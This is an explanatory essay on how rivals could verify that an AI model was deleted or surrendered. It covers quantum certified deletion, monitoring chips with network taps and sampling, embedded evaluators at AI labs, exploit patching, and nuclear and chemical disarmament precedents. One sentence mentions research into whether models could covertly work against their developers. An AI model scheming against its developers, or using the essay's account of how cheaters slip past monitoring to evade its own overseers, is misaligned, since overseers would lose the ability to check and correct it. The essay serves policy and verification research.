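A sender can write a bit into a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. We call them the message basis and the check basis; physicists call them the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring the qubit in the basis the sender used gives the correct bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit. The recipient can't copy the qubit and try both bases, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

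The scheme works as follows:

1. The sender prepares a series of qubits with random bits, choosing one of the two bases at random for each.
2. It uses the bits in the message basis to mask the message, then sends the qubits and the masked message. It keeps a key that records which basis it used for each qubit.
3. If the recipient is to read the message, the sender releases the key. The recipient measures the right qubits in the message basis and removes the mask.
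4. If the recipient is to delete the message, it measures every qubit in the check basis and sends back the results. These are the deletion certificate.
5. The sender compares the certificate with the bits it wrote in the check basis. If they match, it accepts the deletion.

With six qubits, the results might look like this:

| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's basis | message | check | check | message | check | message |
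| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient measures in the message basis | 1 | random | random | 1 | random | 0 |
| Recipient measures in the check basis | random | 0 | 1 | random | 1 | random |

The recipient doesn't know which qubits are which when it has to produce the certificate. If it reads them all in the message basis, it gets the bits that unmask the message, but has to guess the check bits. With 40 check positions, the chance that every guess is right is:

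(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³, or about one in a trillion

A more careful cheat might set aside just one qubit and guess its result. The cheat would pass three times in four, because the qubit may not be a check position and, if it is, the guess may still be right. To make this useless, Broadbent and Islam use a hash function to calculate the mask from all the message bits, so that knowing a few of them reveals practically nothing about the mask.

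Their proof also covers subtler attacks. It relies on an uncertainty relation, which for *n* qubits says roughly that:

uncertainty about the message bits + uncertainty about the check bits ≥ *n*

The uncertainty is measured in bits. A recipient that can predict almost all the check bits must be almost completely uncertain about the message bits.

Real equipment makes errors, so the sender has to accept some wrong answers. If it allows four errors in 40 check positions, a cheat who reads everything has about a one in 11 million chance of passing by guessing, up from one in a trillion. The sender can make up for this by using more qubits.

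A badly designed key-leasing scheme can become insecure if it tolerates errors. In *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, Xu and Takeuchi (2026) consider a borrowed decryption key made of many quantum parts, each of which can unlock the same one-bit message. If the lender allows even one wrong answer when the key is returned, the borrower can keep one part, guess its certificate, and still read every later message. Xu and Takeuchi prevent this with error-correcting codes and a suitably chosen limit on errors. Their method needs no additional quantum processing, but they have only analysed it mathematically.

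### Later schemes and the first experiments

The original scheme works for one message and requires a private key (Qagora, *Prepare-and-Measure Certified Deletion*). Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, extended it to many other kinds of encryption. To mask a single bit, they add up the message bits and record only whether the total is odd or even. In the table above, the message bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the total is even and the mask is 0. Someone missing even one of these bits would know nothing about the mask.

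The sender then encrypts the masked bit and the list of bases in the ordinary way and sends them with the qubits. The recipient must not be able to break that encryption before producing the certificate. Afterwards, even unlimited computing power would not recover the message. Destroying the key to a sealed model gives weaker protection, because the encrypted weights still exist and anyone who later broke the encryption could read them.

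This lasting protection seems to require sending qubits. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes schemes in which the sender communicates with the recipient's quantum computer through ordinary messages. The recipient can keep a record of those messages, which contain enough information to determine the quantum state, so someone with unlimited computing power could probably recover the secret.

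Bartusek and Khurana also show how a server could calculate with encrypted data and then prove that it had deleted the data. Their proof assumes that the server behaves honestly during the calculation. *Obfuscation and outsourced computation with certified deletion* (2023) removes this assumption and shows how to encode a program so that recipients can run it and later prove that they have deleted it. This comes closest to what a surrendered model would need. However, it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of making a program unreadable while it still works. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, call this a strong assumption with no standard implementation.

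Chung and colleagues describe a method that needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit of a long message. In earlier schemes that met the usual security standards, that number grew with the desired level of security and could easily exceed 100. The researchers also describe certificates that anyone can check, which would help if several states wanted to verify the same deletion.

The experiments are much less advanced. Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, reported the first laboratory test, with single photons. Photons with two possible states had an error rate of 0.96 percent, well below the 11 percent at which the method would stop being secure. Photons with four or eight states carried more information and tolerated more noise, but produced more errors, up to 7.2 percent with eight states.

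About 1,000 photons a second made it through the apparatus. In the basic version, each photon used for the message carried 0.84 bits after allowing for errors. If half the photons serve as checks, that is 420 bits a second, and a model compressed to 500 gigabytes would take:

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 420 bits per second ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 300 years

A developer could avoid the delay by encrypting the model in the ordinary way and sending only the 256-bit key as photons. This would take less than a second at the same rate, although a short message would need extra photons to be secure. But the encrypted weights would remain after the recipient deleted the key, so the protection would again depend on nobody ever breaking the encryption.

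Storing the photons is harder than sending them. Hufnagel and colleagues had no quantum memory, so the recipient had to decide at once whether to read or delete. Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory*, added one to a related protocol for quantum money, which uses quantum states as unforgeable banknotes. They stored the photons in a cloud of cold caesium atoms for one microsecond, and calculated that they could store them for at most six microseconds with the protocol still secure. They think other techniques could extend the memory's lifetime to a fraction of a second. A customer that wanted to keep a model for a year before deciding whether to delete it would need to store the photons about five trillion times longer than the six-microsecond limit.

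### Why certified deletion comes too late for a known file

The method would not work for a model whose weights are already known in ordinary form, even with faster equipment and better memories. A deletion certificate covers only what the recipient could learn from the qubits, so a developer could encode the weights in qubits, hand them over and receive a perfect certificate while keeping the original file on its drives.

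Certified deletion therefore does not fit a developer surrendering a model. It lets a sender check that a recipient has deleted a message, and it assumes that the sender already has the message. The developer has to prove deletion as the recipient would, but it has known the weights since training.

The method also fails once a recipient has read the message. Broadbent and Islam point out that the sender must not release the key until it receives the certificate. A recipient that had both the qubits and the key could read the message without disturbing the qubits, write it down, and then produce a valid certificate. Similarly, a borrower with a leased key can decrypt a model during the lease and keep the decrypted weights after returning the key.

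Certified deletion could still show that a customer or an ally had given up a model it received but never decrypted. An ally might store the model for an emergency and later prove that it could no longer use it. But running the model on ordinary chips would require decrypting the weights, which would make the proof worthless. Running it without decrypting it would take something like the deletable programs described above and a quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

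### Why a digital coin can be destroyed

Cryptocurrency users regularly destroy digital property and prove it publicly, without sealed hardware or quantum states. In a method called proof of burn, the owner sends coins to an address for which nobody has the key. The address often contains a readable phrase, which shows that its creator made it up instead of generating it from a key. Finding a key that fits a Bitcoin address would take around 10⁴⁸ attempts. In January 2014, users of a system called Counterparty burned more than 2,100 bitcoins to obtain its new tokens.

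An owner could copy every file connected with the coins before burning them, but the copies would be worthless. Bitcoin's users share a ledger that records every transfer, and the network rejects any attempt to spend coins that the owner has already transferred. A coin has value only because other people accept the ledger's record of it, whereas a copied model works just as well when nobody else accepts it or even knows about it.

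A ledger could control models in the same way only if the chips enforced it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that sealed chips could block certain calculations unless they had a valid licence. If every powerful chip did this, the parties to an agreement could cancel a model's licence and make any spare copy useless. But a few chips made before the scheme would be enough to run the model without a licence.

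### Which models these methods could cover

None of these methods can prove that a developer has given up one of today's leading models. Developers trained these models on machines that they or their cloud providers controlled, and had the weights in readable form, so they could have kept copies. Verification is even harder for models whose developers published the weights, since anyone may have downloaded them.

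A developer could still move an existing model into sealed hardware and destroy the readable copies. It would then have to convince its rival that it had destroyed them all, which is as hard to prove as any other deletion. But sealing the model would prevent new readable copies, so the verifier would have to investigate only the period before the move.

Sealed hardware could also show that a customer had lost access to some existing models. If a government or bank had received a model only in encrypted form, for use on sealed chips, the developer could have those chips destroy their keys. This would support the claim that the customer had lost access only as far as people trusted the chips, and the developer would still have its own copy.

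The methods are most useful for models that nobody has trained yet. A new model would have to start from random numbers inside sealed chips, because a developer that began with an existing model would still have most of the capability outside the chips. If 90 percent of the computing work had gone into the old model, a developer that cheated would need to repeat only the last 10 percent.

If developers trained all new leading models this way, their older, readable models would gradually fall behind. This might reassure a rival that fears losing a military or economic race, because a model several years out of date may give its owner little advantage. It would not reassure anyone worried about biological weapons, because an old model that can help make them remains dangerous after better models appear.

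## The case for assurance that does not depend on deletion

Sealed hardware and quantum states cannot help with a model that a developer already has in readable form. Another view is that rivals should stop asking for proof that no copy exists and instead make sure a kept copy is of little use to its owner. They could make the copy hard to use by checking what the owner's chips are running, or make it likely that an insider would reveal it. For a few capabilities, they could also improve their defences until the copy is worth almost nothing.

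### Checking what declared chips run

A developer that wants to use a kept model on a large scale needs many chips, and inspectors who have registered those chips can ask what they are doing. Baker and colleagues split this into two tasks. Inspectors have to verify that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Each of the six layers of verification could reveal something different about a forbidden model in use:

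| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of which model a chip loaded | States may distrust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Data between chips that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | More computation than the declared work explains | Analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
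| Whistleblower programmes | An insider's report that the model is running | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or reports from spies | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together could detect violations that individual layers missed. Suppose three independent layers each had a 40 percent chance of detecting a forbidden model in use. Together they would have a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, chance of detecting it. If all three found nothing, a rival that began with a 30 percent suspicion that the developer was running the model would lower it to about 8.5 percent, but its suspicion that the developer had kept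 an unused copy would hardly change.

Inspectors could begin interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation, whereas the technical layers still need substantial research.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI, proposes a design for the network taps and their checks. The system is meant to be one that two hostile states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The taps would send the verifier only signed fingerprints of the traffic, while the owner stored the traffic itself. As with the fingerprint records described earlier, the verifier could pick stretches of traffic at random and have the work repeated. Computers in a secure room with no outside connection would repeat it, and only a short answer in an agreed format would leave the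 room, for example that an approved model did the work.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because several processors from different sources would calculate each fingerprint separately and compare results. The owner would see everything the taps send out, and guards, cameras and inspections would protect the wiring. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to point out errors, so it is best read as a plan for a system that engineers still have to build and test against attacks.

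### What a forbidden model would leave in the records

Suppose the owner runs a forbidden model on a monitored server and the verifier picks one of its answers to check. The owner has to claim that an approved model wrote it. When the computers in the secure room give the approved model the same prompt, they get different text, and the fingerprints don't match. The owner might invent a prompt that tells the approved model to repeat the forbidden model's answer word for word, so the taps also have to record the prompts as they come in.

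The number of checks needed depends on how much the owner uses the forbidden model. If it produces one answer in every 1,000, then 3,000 random checks miss it with probability:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent

At one answer in 100,000, the verifier needs about 300,000 checks for the same confidence. That is feasible if Cankaya is right that an automated system could screen millions of pieces of work a day. But sampling does little against someone who needs only a few answers. If a site produces a billion answers, ten of them about how to make a pathogen, and the verifier checks a million, there is about a 1 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten.

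Checking totals is easier but much less precise. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site that draws 10 megawatts runs about 6,700 chips. If inspectors' estimate of the power needed for the declared work could be off by 5 percent, they could miss more than 300 chips, enough to run about 20 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. This supports Cankaya's argument that totals cannot rule out secret work, and that the records have to identify each calculation.

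Cankaya's worst case is a state that secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Rerunning the calculation then produces a perfect match, and only the content of the prompt or answer reveals the violation. A system good enough to detect this could also detect an unapproved model.

To cheat secretly, a party has to escape every check, since a single confirmed mismatch exposes it. But some mismatches will be innocent, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory and the checking software can make mistakes. With a million checks a day and one false alarm per million, the verifier would have to investigate one false alarm a day on average. If it treated every alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, and if it dismissed them all, a cheat could pass off violations as errors. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand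 and agree on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice.

### People who might talk

Machines can't detect a copy that nobody is running, but people who know about it can report it. Engineers know which backups they left undeleted, and managers know which ones they told the engineers to leave. Interviewers can question staff separately about the same week of work and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues also mention that better lie detection might one day help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

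People with the most useful information also risk the most by reporting it. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation, and OpenAI tells employees they have the right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has also had a telephone line for anonymous reports since April 2024, though its own compliance, legal and security teams handle the reports. AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, found OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at the time of its review. Anthropic had also published a policy by then, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not.

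These policies protect someone who reports a company to its government, but they offer little to someone whose government is cheating, because that person would have to inform a foreign power. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An agreement between states could let staff report privately to an international body on a narrow list of subjects, and could offer them and their families somewhere safe to live. The state would still know who had access to the secret, and if only a few people did, it could soon work out who had reported it.

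### Evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator who works in the building every day can notice things that nobody thought to report. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Anthropic already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei conceded "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

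In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It added that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR wider access. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that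 publishing some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators read it and publish their conclusions instead.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot read everything a large AI company produces. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell sells security services, but the comparison is fair, especially since Anthropic uses it too.

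OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access depends on the assignment and may include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and talks with researchers. The assignments are narrow. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's internal tests of model behaviour.

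Critics say this is not what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of employee-level access. The restriction on conversations is the most serious one for verification, because a company with something to hide would not approve the employees who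 knew about it.

None of the announced assignments appears to include looking for models a company claims to have deleted, but evaluators with METR's access at Anthropic could do some of that work. They could check whether the model had disappeared from internal tools, read the deletion logs, and ask engineers about copies on other systems. Without access to the architecture, which METR lacked, they might not be able to tell whether an unlabelled file is the model in question. They also could not see a drive in an executive's safe or a copy an intelligence agency had taken.

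Inspectors are better placed to confirm a pause than a deletion. In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed the main training run of its next leading model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, but an inspector with access to its computing schedules could see whether the run had started.

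In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). However, bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank does not choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators and set the terms.

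### Making every copy worthless

Some capabilities can lose their value without being deleted. A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, and an exploit is the code that does so. If a state reports the flaw to the software's vendor, the vendor can write a patch that removes it. Once a computer installs the patch, no copy of the exploit works on it, including copies that the state has hidden or that thieves have stolen. The verifier can confirm this by running the exploit against a patched computer, so it doesn't have to search for copies.

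A patch protects only the computers that install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw that the US National Security Agency had used in an exploit called EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and in May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers that had not been updated. Attackers can also study a patch to work out which flaw it fixes. Disclosure therefore makes an exploit more widely known just as it starts to become less useful, and the benefit depends on how quickly people update.

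States are reluctant to disclose exploits that only they have. But if two rivals secretly hold the same exploit, each is exposed to it and neither has an exclusive advantage. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed ExTRUST, a system that lets several states compare their secret stocks and learn which exploits they share without revealing the rest. The states can then consider reporting the shared ones to the vendors.

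ExTRUST does this with secure multi-party computation, in which the parties' computers jointly work out an answer from data that each keeps hidden from the others. If states exchanged fingerprints of their exploits instead, each could work out what the other held. Suppose a standard description names one of 100,000 products and one of 1,000 types of flaw. A laptop could calculate the fingerprints of all 100 million possible descriptions in under a minute, and a state could then look up every item on its rival's list.

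Reinhold and colleagues report that, in their tests, the comparison stayed practical as it grew. They also analysed several attacks that a dishonest state might attempt, and report that the system withstands them. The tests did not use any government's real exploits, and no state appears to have used the protocol.

The comparison also misses a match unless both states describe the flaw in exactly the same way. A state can leave its best exploits off the list, or add flaws it only suspects to find out whether a rival knows about them. But unlike a declaration of deleted files, ExTRUST is useful even when the lists are incomplete. If two states find ten exploits in common and the vendors fix the flaws, those ten lose their value whatever else the states have kept.

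The number of matches may be small. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the vendors and estimated that others publicly disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stock within a year. Nobody outside government knows how much secret stocks overlap. The overlap could grow if states search for flaws with similar AI models, which may find the same ones.

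### Which AI capabilities a defence could neutralise

An AI model that finds vulnerabilities is harder to neutralise than a single exploit, because it can look for another flaw after the vendor fixes the first. Defenders would need to run an equally good model on their own software and fix what it finds. If a program had 100 flaws that a model kept by an actor could discover, and defenders fixed 95, the actor could still find the other five, and one may be enough to break in. The kept model becomes less useful as defenders adopt better models, provided they also search old software that nobody maintains.

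Code-breaking may be easier to address. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the US government and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Once everyone has moved, a model that can break only the older methods cannot read new messages. It could still read messages that someone recorded before the change, and the new methods might have weaknesses that a later model could find.

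For biological weapons, defenders can block a later step. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy for such screening. Screening would make it harder for a person with instructions from a kept model to obtain the materials. It does not stop someone who buys from a company that does not screen, owns a DNA synthesiser, or obtains a pathogen from nature. It reduces the value of the model's advice, but by much less than a patch reduces the value of an exploit.

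No comparable defence exists against a model that plans military operations or does scientific research, because there is no single flaw to fix or material to control. Such a model would lose value only as others obtained better ones, which gives nobody a reason to slow development.

### What monitoring gives away

Monitoring may fail because states refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that a tradeoff between transparency and security often rules out any agreement, because even the least access that would show compliance would endanger the inspected state. They find evidence of this in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's resistance to inspectors after 1991.

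Daley applies the argument to AI and explains why some technologies are easier to monitor than others. Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite because silos are large, don't move and have no civilian use. Fermenters are harder to monitor because they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factories around them may be full of legitimate trade secrets. AI data centres fall between the two because they are large and visible, but the same chips may serve ordinary customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

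Cankaya's design answers part of this objection, since prompts and weights never leave the site and the verifier normally receives only fingerprints and short verdicts. But Daley points out that a long series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how many of a country's chips are out of service. The verifier can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the monitoring collected, kept and disclosed, which he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers this unproven against a hostile state.

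The two sides' fears can also make each other worse. A state that worries about espionage restricts the monitoring, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side then demand more access, and the first state worries even more. Daley suggests that the two sides test the monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, so that they can base each request for access on evidence about what the equipment can detect and what it leaks. Secrecy is a stronger objection to taps and resident evaluators than to patches, because reporting a flaw doesn't give anyone access to a data centre.

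### What happens when monitoring ends

A state or company can also expel its monitors. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 supports outside audits, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord obliges no one to allow them. The companies say they "believe" each of them "should" introduce controls, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly.

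A law like the one Amodei proposes would make it harder for a company to withdraw, though not for a state. Withdrawal would at least warn the rival, which would notice at once that the taps had stopped sending data. The warning would be short if the state had kept the model, because it could load the weights onto its data centres within hours. The rival would therefore need to prepare its response beforehand, such as sanctions or plans to restart its own work. A rival that had relied on a false claim of deletion would be worse off, because it would get no warning.

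Patches don't have this weakness. A state that leaves an agreement cannot make a vendor bring back a flaw that it has fixed.

### Machines that nobody declared

Taps and meters work only where inspectors have installed them. Baker and colleagues study only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes a single copy of a model running on 16 chips in an ordinary office. Spies or insiders might reveal such a machine, but neither is certain to.

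The argument is that even if a state keeps a copy of a model, monitoring limits large-scale use, because the state would have to hide whole data centres or risk detection by using declared ones. Daley adds that discovering a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it is too late to prevent the danger. A kept model has already been copied, so assurance depends on how soon inspectors notice large-scale use.

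When a capability can be used with only a few answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, inspectors would have to rely on DNA screening, vaccines and people willing to share what they know.

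## What disarmament inspectors could and could not establish

A verifier that relies on monitoring accepts that it may never know whether the other side kept something back. Inspectors of physical weapons have faced the same doubt, even though a bomb or a rifle is far harder to copy than a file. South Africa, Iraq and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) all gave up weapons between 1990 and 2005, and each then had to persuade others that nothing was left.

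### South Africa's missing uranium

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. In February 1990 he ordered the bombs dismantled and their highly enriched uranium melted down. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it declared its uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that treaty members do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it did not mention the bombs. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argues that South Africa had no duty to disclose them, because the treaty's obligations apply only from the day a country joins.

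The inspectors' first report shows how much a careful search can miss. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) found no evidence that the declared lists of nuclear sites and material were incomplete. By then the inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and looked around a corrugated-metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. It was probably the corrugated-iron shed that, according to Stumpf, South Africa had put up at its Kalahari test site over one of two shafts dug for a nuclear test. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, which was correct because South Africa never carried out the test.

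De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993 and invited the inspectors to examine what remained. Their most important question was whether South Africa had declared all its bomb-grade uranium.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need in much higher concentrations. An enrichment plant turns it into a small amount of product that is rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, that is poor in it. Apart from losses, any uranium-235 that went into the plant and is not in the tails should be in the product. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated the amounts for the plant that supplied the bombs:

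295,880 kg of natural uranium × 0.711% = 2,103.7 kg of uranium-235

295,038 kg of tails × 0.456% = 1,345.4 kg of uranium-235

2,103.7 − 1,345.4 = 758.3 kg of uranium-235 in the product

The weak point was the tails. The plant's managers thought them almost worthless and never measured them accurately. They had filled the storage cylinders in layers, and the share of uranium-235 varied from 0.2 to 0.6 percent over the years. South Africa's own estimate of the average could easily be off by 0.071 percentage points (one standard deviation). That sounds small, but the plant had left about 370,600 kg of tails in all, including those from making reactor fuel:

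370,643 kg × 0.071% ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Two standard deviations, the usual margin for 95 percent confidence, come to 526 kg. Cochran assumes that one South African bomb needed up to 60 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 54 kg of uranium-235. The margin of error was therefore enough uranium-235 for nearly ten bombs, more than South Africa ever built.

South African officials said only that the 526 kg was more than five times the actual gap between the calculation and the uranium in storage. Cochran infers from this that 88 to 105 kg was missing, or about two bombs' worth. The officials believed the missing uranium was in the enrichment tails. Cochran replied that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap, and that only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any uranium.

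The inspectors dealt with the problem by estimating how much the plant could have produced. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American government laboratory PNNL, one of them explains that he used 15 years of operating records to reconstruct the plant's history and estimate its losses. He gave his own figure before learning what South Africa had declared, so the declaration could not influence him.

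Verification in South Africa depended on luck as well as skill. The safeguards agreement required the country to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors could compare the enrichment plant's production logs with transfers of material and, from 1980 on, with its electricity consumption. Engineers who had worked there explained chemical losses peculiar to its process. One inspector says he and his colleagues would have had no chance without that help.

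In September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output matched the declared amount. The report does not give the amount of uranium that remained unexplained. This kind of estimate is good evidence against a large hidden stock, but much weaker evidence against one hidden bomb.

Foreign intelligence was a poor substitute for the plant's records. Declassified files posted by the National Security Archive (2006) show that American agencies had failed to penetrate the programme's secrecy. The IAEA's member states took note of the 1993 report and asked South Africa to remain fully transparent. Inspectors returned to the main sites in 2004. The agency's statement for 2010, 19 years after South Africa joined the treaty, was the first to include it among the countries where the agency had found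 no sign of undeclared nuclear material, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

### What happened to the drawings and the software

The inspectors knew less about the rest of the programme. They compared the logbooks kept while each bomb was being built with the lists made when engineers took it apart, and the serial numbers on the surviving parts matched. But South Africa had kept no record of dismantling its first device, or of how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used.

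Sources disagree even about when South Africa dismantled its weapons. Stumpf says that it had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined the treaty. Kelley (2020) writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the weapons stayed in storage, intact except for their uranium, until 1993, in case the government wanted to restart the programme. Kelley was the only permanent member of the IAEA team with clearance to study the bomb designs.

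The IAEA team counted a part as destroyed if nobody could still measure its critical dimensions or recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no quicker or cheaper than designing or building a new one. The team applied a similar test to the Kalahari shafts, which South Africa filled with sand and reinforced concrete until digging new ones would have been easier. A deleted file fails this test if a copy exists anywhere, because restoring it takes minutes.

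South Africa also said that it had destroyed its drawings and computer software, according to NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023). Its nuclear disarmament is the most successful so far, but hardly anyone checked these materials, which could be copied. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents a week before he revealed its existence, and officials finished the day before his speech. The independent auditor who tracked the uranium did not oversee this work. Kelley reports that the engineers in charge concentrated on mechanical parts and paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes. South Africa also barred questions about foreign suppliers, including suppliers of codes.

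Uranium leaves physical traces on equipment and parts, but copying computer code does not. At a small test site near Potchefstroom that South Africa had not disclosed, inspectors picked up a metal fragment and found traces of highly enriched uranium on it. They questioned their hosts without saying why and learned that engineers had made the part on the same lathes as the bomb cores.

The inspectors' own records fared no better than South Africa's. Kelley writes that the IAEA kept the detailed notes and photographs locked up, and that by 2004 almost nobody could find them. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year.

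### Iraq's destruction without witnesses

Most of the inspectors who went to South Africa had been working in Iraq and, Kelley recalls, expected more of the lying and interference they had met there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council had required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. That April, Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and denied having any biological ones. That summer, it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared. It admitted destroying the missiles and chemical weapons in March 1992, and the biological weapons only in 1995.

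The first UN inspection body, UNSCOM, had to count destroyed weapons from their wreckage. This worked well for missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scuds from the Soviet Union, a total Iraq could not change, and by January 1999 UNSCOM had accounted for all but two. Iraq said it had destroyed 85 on its own, and inspectors identified the remains of 83, mainly from their engines.

Sales records also exposed the biological programme. Foreign companies had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraq's hospitals could use. UNSCOM could not trace about 17 tonnes of it, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He was largely right, but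 the inspectors could not tell whether he was being truthful or knew about every weapon.

Liquids were much harder for inspectors to account for than missiles. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and that in 1991 it had poured away what was left. Soil samples could show that someone had dumped anthrax at a site, but could not reliably show how much.

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began work there in November 2002 and inherited its unresolved questions. UNMOVIC obtained an Iraqi air force document which indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, although Iraq had declared dropping 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden them, or its wartime records might have been poor.

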